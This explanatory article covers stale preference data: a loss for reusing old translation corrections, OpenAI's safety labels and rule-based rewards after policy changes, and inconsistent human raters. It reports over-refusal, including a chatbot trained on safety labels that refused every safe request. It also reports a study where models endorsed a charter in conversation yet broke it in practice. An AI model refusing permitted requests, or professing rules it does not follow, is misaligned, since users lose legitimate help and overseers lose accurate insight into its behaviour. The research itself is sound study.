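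DPO rewards a policy only for raising the probability of the correction relative to that of the old output. This ratio quadruples if the correction becomes twice as likely and the old output half as likely. It also quadruples if the correction becomes eight times as likely and the old output twice as likely, or if the correction becomes half as likely and the old output an eighth as likely. With β at 0.1, the DPO loss is about 0.63 in all three cases, even though the model writes clumsy text much more often in the second.

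D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, described this danger with a hypothetical model whose answers usually score 9 out of 10. If the preferred answers in its training data score 8 and the rejected ones 6, raising the probability of the preferred answers can make the model worse.

Making both responses less likely is risky because other responses must become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small models to prefer "No" to "Never" and found that the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. In a larger test, DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The effect was strongest for pairs of responses that the model represented internally as similar. Post-edits may be prone to this effect because they usually share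 much of their text with the draft.

The loss also has no term for what the current model would have written, so in the example it does nothing to preserve "your postcode" or the plural "dates". In *BAPO*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024) tracked how likely a small model, Phi-3-mini, was to give its original responses as they trained it on the tastes of particular users. DPO made those responses less likely, even though the training pairs didn't include them.

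Finally, DPO adds up the changes in log-probability over a whole response. If one word becomes ten times as likely and another a tenth as likely, the changes cancel out, and the loss is the same as if neither had changed. This makes the loss a crude way to control training when two words out of ten are wrong.

### The three parts of StalePO

Dhaipule and colleagues took one remedy for each problem from earlier work and combined them in a single loss:

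$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\sigma(\tilde r_w)-\sigma(\tilde r_w-\tilde r_l)}_{\text{downward pressure}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{\max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}{\pi(y_b\mid x)}\right)}_{\text{anchor}}$$

*Downward pressure.* The correction's score is r̃_w and the old output's is r̃_l. Leaving aside the token-level term for now, these are the scores DPO uses, and both start at zero. The first part of the loss shrinks as the correction becomes less likely, and the second shrinks as the gap between the two scores widens. At the start, these pressures on the correction cancel, so the first update lowers only the old output's score. Once a gap has opened, the correction's score starts to fall too. The pressure on it can reverse if it falls further below zero than the width of the gap, which is why the paper describes only a tendency towards lower probabilities.

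This term comes from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, who also tested when it helps. On a dataset in which models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written about 80% of the preferred answers, the term raised that model's benchmark score by an average of 0.6 points, while DPO lowered it by 0.7. On pairs whose preferred answers were better than the model's own, the term lowered the score by 5.2 points. A developer therefore needs to know whether the stored responses are better or worse than the current model's.

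*The anchor.* Before training, the team sampled one translation y_b from the new model for every source text. If training makes that translation half as likely, the penalty is λ ln 2, or about 0.69λ. If training makes it more likely, the penalty is zero. Lee and colleagues designed this one-sided penalty to stop a model from losing its general abilities while it adapts to one person's taste.

*Token-level KL.* A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it has a probability for every possible next token. The full score includes a measure of how far these distributions have moved:

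$$\tilde r(x,y)=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y^{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y^{<t})\big)\right)$$

The sum runs over the T tokens of the response, and y^{<t} means the tokens before position t. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for ordinary preference training. A KL divergence is never negative, so changes at different positions cannot cancel. Suppose the probability of one token rises from 5% to 50% while another falls from 50% to 5%. The logarithms add up to zero, but the two divergences add up to about 1.3, if all other tokens at each position count as one alternative. Since the loss tends to push both scores down, it also tends to hold these divergences down. The reference model comes first in the formula, so the divergence is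 large when the policy gives very little probability to words that were plausible under the reference model. This discourages the policy from putting all its probability on a few words.

None of the loss's three parts directly rewards the ideal translation, "Enter your postcode to see delivery dates." The loss lowers the probability of both stored sentences and protects that of the new model's stilted one. The model can therefore improve only by generalising, learning across thousands of pairs that words like "enter" are less bad than words like "input".

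### Data and results

For Hindi, Dhaipule and colleagues filtered the corrections with a classifier built on the language model Kimi K2.5. It kept those that replaced formal words with conversational ones, turned passive sentences into active ones or tidied punctuation, which left about 24,000 training examples. For Turkish, the team kept all the corrections, about 10,000 examples. The prompts already contained the style guide and a list of approved terms.

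The test sets had 5,000 segments per language, from a different period than the training data. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each translation pass or fail on seven dimensions: legality, markup, terminology, local conventions such as units, style, accuracy and fluency. The main measure is the *all-pass rate*, the share of segments that pass on all seven. The table shows percentage-point changes on Hindi relative to the untrained GPT-OSS model.

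| Training method | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | All-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the corrections | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| DPO | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| DPO with token-level KL | +1.4 | +1.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| DPO with anchor | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Downward pressure only | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| Downward pressure and anchor | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +7.4 |
| StalePO | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 |

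DPO hardly changed the model here. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrections offers some indirect evidence about their quality, because a model trained to imitate them should take on their strengths and faults. The fine-tuned model's pass rates rose on the three dimensions shown and fell on the other four, with the largest drop, 3.3 points, on terminology. This fits with the corrections being better in some respects and worse in others, though three out of seven dimensions is rather many for a "small subset".

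On Turkish, StalePO raised the all-pass rate by 4.6 points, while DPO lowered it by 0.2. The new model already had fewer style problems in Turkish, and the gains on individual measures were small, with 2.3 points on style and 1.3 on fluency.

Professional translators then checked 2,000 of the Hindi segments on the same seven dimensions. They found that the all-pass rate rose by 13.8 points, close to the AI judge's figure. The translators and the judge differed more on individual dimensions. The translators found a gain of 37.3 points in fluency, more than twice the judge's estimate, and a loss of 3.5 points in accuracy, compared with the judge's 5.4.

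The corrections probably didn't cause the accuracy loss, since imitating them raised accuracy. Dhaipule and colleagues attribute the loss to the model simplifying where it shouldn't, and the translators traced most of it to minor cases of text left untranslated. A model that has learned to favour English loanwords could easily leave too much in English. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case of this kind of overshoot in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Their model averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer before they trained it on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two. It learned to prefer more headings but learned no upper limit, and ended up with 81 per answer.

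### How firm the evidence is

Each result comes from one training run. The paper's margins of error, such as 0.4 points for StalePO's all-pass gain, cover only the variation between five rounds of translation by the same trained model. Experiments by Ziegler and colleagues showed that OpenAI's early summarisers varied a lot between training runs, so the difference between 7.4 and 14.9 points is less certain than it looks. The larger difference, between those two methods and the five that barely raised the all-pass rate, is harder to attribute to chance.

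The paper calls the three parts of its method "jointly necessary", which is too strong. Downward pressure and the anchor achieved half of the gain without the token-level term. The team also didn't test the anchor and the token-level term without downward pressure. The evidence that the anchor is necessary is stronger, because when the team removed it and kept the other two parts, the scores stayed near those of the untrained model.

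Surprisingly, a penalty for departing from the model's own answers allowed the model to change more. Dhaipule and colleagues observed that training with downward pressure alone drifted steadily away from those answers, while the anchored versions settled within 70 steps. Early stopping may help explain the result, because the team kept whichever checkpoint did best on validation data, so a run that soon went wrong would be represented by a version from near its start. The learning rate may also have contributed. The team tuned β and other coefficients separately for each method but lists a single learning rate for all of them, which may have suited some losses better than others.

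The paper omits the absolute pass rates because of company policy. A 15-point rise from 20% to 35% would repair fewer than a fifth of the failing segments, whereas a rise from 80% to 95% would repair three quarters. The method's practical value is hard to judge without knowing which case is closer to the truth.

The AI judge's results also call for some caution. The human check on Hindi supports its overall verdict, but no human checked the Turkish results. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared four other models with human annotators and found particularly low agreement on minor errors, which account for most of StalePO's accuracy loss.

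It is also unclear how much of the Hindi gain came from the loss and how much from the filter. The classifier selected corrections that made the text more conversational, and the judge rewarded text that followed a conversational style guide. Training with DPO on the same filtered data produced no gain, so the filter alone wasn't enough. But the team reports no StalePO run on unfiltered Hindi corrections. The Turkish results can't replace that comparison because the language, the amount of data and the model's starting quality all differ.

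### Old corrections as a test

Stale corrections can also mislead a developer who uses them to measure quality. Translation researchers often score a system by how closely its output matches a human reference, and BLEU, the best-known such measure, counts shared sequences of words. When Dhaipule and colleagues used the stored corrections as references, imitation had the highest BLEU score, 45.8, compared with 37.4 for the untrained model. StalePO had the lowest, 36.4. In one case it lost credit for writing "enter" as a loanword, as the style guide required, because the stored correction used the formal Hindi verb. A team relying on BLEU would have chosen imitation over StalePO, which translators found to be a clear improvement. Part of StalePO's lower score may still reflect real errors, given its loss of accuracy.

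Human references are becoming less reliable as a standard elsewhere too. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examines human ratings from an annual translation competition in which judges score the reference alongside the machine translations. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, it ranked first in none of three, and the two English-German references came sixth and ninth out of 19. Between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one error, depending on the language pair and year. These are ordinary reference translations, not corrections of an older system's output, so the problem isn't limited to post-editing.

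### When ordinary methods are enough

Geng and colleagues give the best reason to doubt that inferior preferred responses need a special loss. They removed answers by stronger models from a public preference dataset, leaving pairs in which even the preferred answer came from a model weaker than the one being trained. Training Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, but DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5. In a larger experiment, DPO on pairs written by models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 57.2 to 63.4, which matched the result of training on a dataset built with much stronger models.

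These findings agree with Amazon's on imitation but not on DPO. Geng and colleagues found that DPO worked best when the two responses differed by at least about 0.55 points on a five-point quality scale and the preferred one was not much worse than the model's own response. Amazon's corrections may not have met one of these conditions, but Dhaipule and colleagues measured neither. Results elsewhere are mixed. In *CroCo* (2026), a multilingual model gained at most 1.7 points from DPO on another model's responses, and often nothing, whereas DPO on its own responses came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings.

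Imitation is a good choice when the corrections are still better than the model's own output. Berger, Exel and colleagues started with an untuned base model whose English-German translations scored 94.8 on an automatic quality measure, against 97.0 for the human post-edits. Imitation raised the model's score to 97.0, and preference training then raised it to 97.6. Dhaipule and colleagues recommend imitation in such cases because StalePO would push the model away from text it should copy. They add that StalePO cannot help once the new model is better on every dimension, because S is then empty.

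Another option is to keep the human text and replace the old draft. *Data-Efficient Domain Adaptation for LLM-based MT using Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2025) pairs translations that people have approved with the current model's fresh output, and treats that output as the rejected response. This updates the comparison with little extra work, but it assumes that the stored translation is better. That would often be false for Amazon's corrections, and the model would learn to prefer "the postal code of yourself" to its own better phrase.

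Amazon could also have used its seven automatic checks to rank several new translations of each text, which would have produced on-policy pairs without more work from translators. Dhaipule and colleagues consider it impractical to generate new responses during training at their volume, and they did not test any method that does so. Without that comparison, their results show that old corrections can still improve a stronger model, but not that reusing them was the best way to improve it.

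## OpenAI's safety labels after the rules change

A label at OpenAI can become wrong when the company changes the rules that raters apply, even if the responses stay the same, whereas Amazon's corrections went stale because a better model arrived. As its models improve and people use them in new ways, OpenAI revises its rules on what ChatGPT should refuse, so safety labels are particularly likely to become wrong this way.

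### One request under two sets of rules

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety rules for GPT-5. The earlier rules required models to refuse outright any request that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. Under the new rules, a response is unsafe if it provides "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to harm. A model may now answer a question about car thieves' most effective strategies, but only with a broad overview of commonly known methods.

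Suppose a rater compares three invented responses to that question:

- **Refusal:** "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."
- **Overview:** Thieves look for unlocked cars, relay the signal from a wireless key or tow the car away, and a steering lock deters many of them.
- **Instructions:** The tools and steps for starting a particular model without its key.

The rater should rank the refusal first under the old rules and the overview first under the new ones, with the instructions last under both. A stored label that ranks the refusal above the overview is now wrong, but one that ranks the refusal above the instructions is still right. Both labels record a refusal ranked above an answer, so a developer has to reread the answers to tell them apart.

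Adding some new labels may not be enough to outweigh the old ones. If the dataset contains 900 old labels favoring the refusal and 100 new labels favoring the overview, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the refusal scores ln 9, or about 2.2 points, higher than the overview. The developer would need another 800 new labels just to make the scores equal.

Reversing every old label where the rater preferred a refusal would not work either, because the new rules are stricter in some cases. Yuan and colleagues show OpenAI's o3 model giving full technical specifications for igniting fireworks electrically, because the request showed no sign of bad intent. GPT-5 left out the numbers and suggested industry standards and suppliers' data sheets. A rater who judged the request by its apparent intent could have approved o3's answer, which is unsafe under the new rules.

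### Outdated feedback and the hotline number

OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says that a change in safety policy might make existing feedback outdated, so that the company needs new data. Lilian Weng, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, told VentureBeat in 2024 that her team spent a long time discussing the nuances of a policy and that "by the end, the policy may have already evolved".

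OpenAI's best-known example is about vague rules more than changed ones. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report that some raters, when ranking responses to requests about self-harm, favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline. The number would not have helped users in other regions, so these labels were wrong for most of the world from the start. Mu and colleagues note that fixing such a problem often means relabelling or collecting new data.

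The example rules in Mu and colleagues' 2024 paper treat any referral to specific resources as a flaw, and they rate a sample reply with the US hotline number "less good". By August 2025, OpenAI was training ChatGPT to refer people to the 988 hotline in the US, to Samaritans in the UK and to an international directory elsewhere, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). A label favouring the US number is therefore wrong under the 2024 example rules. Under the 2025 practice, it is right for a user in Ohio but wrong for one in Leeds. Mu and colleagues stress that their rules were simplified examples and not OpenAI's real ones, so the difference does not prove that the company reversed its position.

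OpenAI used to specify one ideal behaviour for all users and later added protections for those it knows are under 18. A label from before that change may be right for an adult but wrong for a 15-year-old.

### How Rule-Based Rewards work

Mu and colleagues address this by storing the rules instead of the verdicts. They first sort requests into categories and assign each category a type of response. A *hard refusal* is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A *soft refusal*, for someone in distress, acknowledges the person's feelings and encourages them to seek help. The model should comply with all other requests, including harmless ones that sound dangerous.

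They then break the desired behaviour into *propositions*, yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's morals". A language model, the *grader*, reads the conversation and judges each proposition separately. Its probability of answering "yes" is the score for that proposition. The researchers chose this design because language models are more accurate on narrow questions than when applying a long rulebook all at once.

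*Ranking rules* sort the combinations of propositions into classes. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, a short apology with a plain refusal is ideal, a judgmental refusal is worse, and a response with forbidden content comes last. The grader's probabilities also give a probability for each of five such classes. The total reward for response y to prompt x is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y)=r(x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

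Here r is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on judgments of helpfulness. Each φ is the grader's probability for a proposition or a class, and w is its weight. The number of weights ranges from 18 to 23, depending on the type of response.

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these might be one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with forbidden content. The correct order follows from the ranking rules, so no human has to judge the set. For each pair in which y_a should rank above y_b, the loss is

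$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b)-R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

It falls to zero once the better response leads by at least one point. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop.

Invented scores for the car-theft question show what happens when the rules change:

| Response | Helpfulness score | Rule reward, old rules | Total, old rules | Rule reward, new rules | Total, new rules |
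|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.5 | +2.0 | 2.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Overview | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | +0.5 | 2.5 |
| Instructions | 2.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |

The helpfulness scores are the same under both sets of rules. The developer changes only the part of the reward that depends on the rules, and this reverses the ranking of the refusal and the overview.

### Results

In the main comparison, Mu and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot about the size of GPT-4. The first learned only from helpfulness judgments. The second also learned from human safety labels, and the third used Rule-Based Rewards in place of those labels. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which version produced them. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so a chatbot needs to do well on both to score highly.

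| Safety training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-trained chatbot's lead over the helpfulness-only one is small, given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 points. The two differ more on a harder test of 790 unsafe prompts from a public collection of real conversations. The helpfulness-only chatbot avoided unsafe content 69% of the time, the rule-trained one 96%, and the one trained on human labels 99.8%. A developer who cares much more about unsafe answers than about needless refusals could reasonably prefer the chatbot trained on human labels, despite its lower F1.

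The human labels in this comparison were new, so it doesn't measure staleness. The annotators knew the current rules and had been labelling similar prompts for months. The model trained on their labels refused too much mainly because the data was imbalanced. The first attempt refused every safe request in the evaluation set, and the researchers found that too few comparisons for safe requests included a refusal marked as bad. Safety data caused this problem even though it made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The team repaired the dataset by inserting refusals from a handwritten list of about 50, and the 91.7 comes from the repaired version.

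Mu and colleagues tested outdated labels in a less prominent experiment. They trained a smaller chatbot, with and without the rules, against a reward model that had learned from old safety data.

| Safety training, smaller chatbot | F1 | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 89.9 | 0% |
| Outdated human labels | 87.7 | 0% |
| Current human labels | 85.7 | 93.8% |
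| Rule-Based Rewards | 94.1 | 76.7% |
| Outdated human labels and Rule-Based Rewards | 94.2 | 75.2% |

Training the chatbot on outdated labels gave an F1 score no worse than training it on current ones, but the chatbot never produced the short, plain refusal that the current rules required. A broad measure like F1 can thus hide a complete failure to learn a behaviour that the company has since specified. Adding the rules to the outdated labels raised F1 to 94.2, about the same as using the rules without any old safety labels. The rules therefore made up for the old labels, but there is no sign that keeping those labels helped.

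The paper describes the old data only as outdated, so it is impossible to tell how much the rules had changed. The scores also come from the same set of propositions that supplied the training reward, which favours the chatbots trained on that reward. In the main comparison, however, human judges ranked the three versions in the same order as the automatic measure did.

The method also needs a capable grader. Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes against human answers. The smallest judged 43.8% of propositions correctly, worse than a coin toss, and the next two scored 68.1% and 74.8%. The largest, trained with about 200 times as much computing power as the next largest, reached 93.6%. It was right over 99% of the time on threats and insults, but only 82.9% of the time on whether a response gave a complete and accurate answer. The team had refined the grader's prompts on the same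 examples, so accuracy on new responses may be lower.

### What a developer must redo

OpenAI presents quick updates as a main advantage of the method. How much work an update takes depends on whether the propositions already cover the distinctions in the new rules. The table shows Mu and colleagues' procedure applied to two possible rule changes.

| Component | Change 1: referrals to resources become desirable | Change 2: general advice on crime becomes acceptable, actionable advice does not |
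|---|---|---|
| Hand labels | Keep | Add labels for "actionable" |
| Grader's prompts | Edit any description of the old rule | Write and test a new one |
| Ranking rules | Reverse one entry | Add an entry and reclassify requests |
| Synthetic responses | Rerank, and generate new ideal ones | Generate new ones |
| Weights | Refit | Refit |
| Helpfulness reward model | Keep | Keep |
| Chatbot | Train again | Train again |

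The last row matters because the reward affects the chatbot only during training. The developer can revise the reward in an afternoon, but users will see the old behaviour until the developer trains and releases a new version.

The method still depends on stored human judgments, because researchers refined the grader's prompts using 518 responses they had labelled by hand. Most of these labels should stay accurate when the rules change, since they describe a response without ranking it. For example, whether a reply gives a hotline number doesn't depend on the company's policy on hotlines. The labels for "disallowed content" are an exception because they depend on what the company chooses to disallow.

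The helpfulness reward model is more of a concern. It learned from existing preference pairs and can misjudge new kinds of responses, as Meta's older reward models did. The weights are fitted around its scores, so replacing it means fitting them again. Its training data contained no unsafe requests, yet training the smaller chatbot with this reward model alone reduced unsafe responses. Mu and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness data favored polite responses. If so, the judgments contain preferences that no one wrote down as rules, and editing the rules would not remove them.

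Because the reward is a sum, a high enough helpfulness score can also outweigh the penalty for breaking a rule. OpenAI's later method for GPT-5, described by Yuan and colleagues, prevents this by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. With invented scores, instructions for stealing a car might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. An overview with scores of 0.8 and 1 gets 0.8, and a bare refusal with 0.2 and 1 gets 0.2. An outdated helpfulness model can therefore no longer give a clearly unsafe response a high reward, though it can still rank the wrong safe response highest.

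Mu and colleagues also expect rules to be harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay. A rule can ban slang, but coherence is much harder to break into yes-or-no statements, so they propose leaving such qualities to human preferences. Weng argued to VentureBeat that human labeling also needs detailed rules. Asking raters which response is "safer" is too vague, she said, and once the company has made the instructions specific enough for people to follow, it has the same rules it would give a model. Her argument is persuasive for refusals but less so for essays, because a reader can often tell which of two essays is better without being able to state a rule.

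### Training on the text of the rules

OpenAI originally meant its *Model Spec*, a public document on how its models should behave, partly as guidance for data labelers, according to RTInsights' *OpenAI’s New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning*. The company has since begun to teach models written rules directly. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method in which a model first reasons about and answers prompts that include the relevant safety rules. The developer then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on its own reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules. The model then goes through reinforcement learning with a reward model that has access to the rules.

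No human labels the answers, so the developer can generate a new dataset automatically after a rule change. *Deliberative alignment* does not provide the rules or data outsiders would need to reproduce the method. *STAR-1* (2025) offers an open version with rules for eight categories of harm and about 1,000 training examples.

A model trained this way still applies the rules it learned in training. For the separate task of classifying content as safe or unsafe, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents classifiers that read the rules each time they judge a text, so a developer can change the rules without retraining. OpenAI still used stored judgments to train the internal version, rewarding it for matching human experts, and it concedes that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform better.

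In the same release, OpenAI tested the new classifiers on a dataset it had labelled for a 2022 paper. Its rules had changed since then, so it had to adapt one of the current rules for the test. Without that adjustment, a classifier could have been marked wrong for correctly following the newer rule.

Rule changes also complicate comparisons between models of different ages. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tests OpenAI's models on 596 prompts, using scoring guides checked against human labels. GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. Guo and Wolfe attribute part of the rise to changes made to the Spec after the older models were trained, and they expect to revise the test whenever the Spec changes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead, so even the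 newest model may lag behind it.

OpenAI still relies on human judgment alongside written rules in the most delicate cases. For an October 2025 update to GPT-5, it wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses in conversations about mental health. On a new test based on those guides, compliance rose from 27% for the August version to 92%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, some by writing ideal responses and others by rating the model's. When clinicians rated the same responses, they agreed 71 to 77% of the time. If a model alone applied the guides, the labels would be more uniform but would not show where experts disagree.

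### Leftover examples of an old rule

If written rules could determine what a model learns from its examples, a developer might keep old data and change only the rules. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found some support for this idea. They trained two copies of a model on documents about different values, then fine-tuned both on the same statements of preference about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The copy trained on documents about affordability then favoured cheaper art and transport, while the copy trained on documents about American culture favoured pro-American opinions. Models prepared this way also needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to reach the same level of good behaviour on a safety test.

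The cheese preferences fitted both sets of values, but an outdated label contradicts the new rule. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested examples that contradict a rule. A model read documents about a charter for assigning ships' crews, then trained on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A second model, trained with 164 of the decisions (2%) replaced by ones that favoured profit over the charter, followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation, both models described and endorsed the charter about equally, so a developer who only asked them about their rules would have missed the difference.

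The setting was fictional, and the other 98% of the examples gave no evidence for either motive. A developer who also adds plenty of examples of the new rule should see a smaller effect. Models trained only on decisions that favoured the charter followed the rules those decisions demonstrated, but were much less reliable on two rules that appeared only in the documents. The larger model followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter.

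OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also found that the effects of such documents tend to disappear after further training in reasoning. A developer who changes a rule must therefore add new demonstrations of it and remove the old examples that contradict it. Finding those old examples is much easier if each label records which version of the guidelines the rater followed.

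## Raters who score the same chatbot answer twice

Even when the model and the rules stay the same, a stored label can mislead because the rater would not give it again. PRISM is a public dataset of conversations in which people score chatbots' replies out of 100. One rater saw the same reply to "Hello" three times, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found this example while searching two public datasets for raters who contradicted themselves.

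### Searching for contradictions

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to turn each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is close to the embeddings of texts with similar meanings. They then paired prompts that the same person had rated if the similarity between their embeddings was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 candidate pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

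The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers say that the two prompts in four of those pairs deserve different scores. In one pair, both prompts are requests about a school's student records, but the second is for a wider range of personal details. The researchers' later analysis implies that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought a rater should.

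The other three pairs make the same request in different words, so they are a better test. Raters gave scores more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time, and 16 to 30 points apart another 12.5% of the time. Large gaps occurred 5% of the time for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, but 24% of the time for two requests to tamper with a nuclear reactor. One rater gave 100 to the request that mentioned overriding "boron control systems" and 0 to the one that mentioned "manipulating boron levels". A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, which is a matter of opinion.

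The 19.9% figure for PRISM is harder to interpret. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies, so some of the gaps may reflect real differences between replies. An appendix gives a rate of 54.9% for a wider pool of about 44,000 pairs at the same similarity threshold. That pool probably includes different replies to the same prompt, since the rate hardly changes whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical. The researchers report an average gap of 23.7 points alongside the 19.9%, but this average seems to come from the wider pool too. If four fifths of the gaps were under 15 points, as the 19.9% rate implies, the rest would have to average nearly 60 points to produce it.

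### Four kinds of inconsistent answer

Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which the same rater had scored the same model's identical reply to an identical prompt. They sorted these into four types:

| Type | Example | Scores | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A correct answer about burying a geocache, a container hidden for a treasure hunt | 89, 15 | 25 | Leave out or give less weight |
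| Constructed preference | A neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 | Improve the question and use the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | 1 | Train on it |

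A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion. The idea comes from Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. A *constructed preference* is one formed when the question is asked, so a rater might find the neutral reply about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive the next.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of situations has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable. But a label that comes from a non-attitude reflects no preference, so the model learns nothing from it about what people want.

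All 44 cases had already shown a gap of at least 15 points, so the 57% share of non-attitudes does not estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. The sorting was also partly circular. The researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content and decided that nobody could about a greeting, so it is unsurprising that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar small talk were classed as non-attitudes.

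Some of them may have better explanations. One rater gave 100 and then 50 to the same polite reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice." The appendix describes PRISM's scores as holistic ratings of full conversations, so the rater may have been scoring the earlier advice, which could have been good in one conversation and mediocre in the other.

### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict?

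To see whether inconsistency affects the majority's judgment, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms rater an *inconsistency ratio* for each kind of harm, such as privacy or self-harm:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within one kind of harm}}{\text{expected variance for as many of the rater's scores drawn at random}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within one kind of harm as across unrelated prompts. Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the others, and the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters who voted on whether each prompt scored above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

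Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable raters are systematically more lenient, but part of this pattern could come from how people use the scale. Suppose two raters score five privacy prompts, from mild to serious. A strict rater gives 85, 90, 95, 100 and 100, with a variance of 34. A lenient one gives 20, 35, 50, 70 and 90, with a variance of 616. If random sets of prompts have a variance of 900 for both raters, the ratios of privacy variance to random variance are 0.04 and 0.68. The lenient rater looks far less consistent because the strict rater's scores are all near the top of the scale, where they can't differ much. Yet each rater might give exactly the same scores again next month.

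The simulation also didn't test how many verdicts would flip with a randomly chosen half of the raters. According to the appendix, using only the consistent raters flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, but using only the inconsistent ones flipped 11, and a random half would presumably flip some close calls as well. The researchers call it an open question whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

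Screening raters in advance would be difficult because age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, and the raters didn't fall into distinct good and bad groups.

### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging over a large dataset removes random errors but not systematic ones. PluriHarms contains an example of each. For two equivalent questions about computer security, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were almost the same, 48.2 and 49.3. For the two reactor prompts, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Adding more raters would not close that gap, because the wording shifted scores across the group as a whole.

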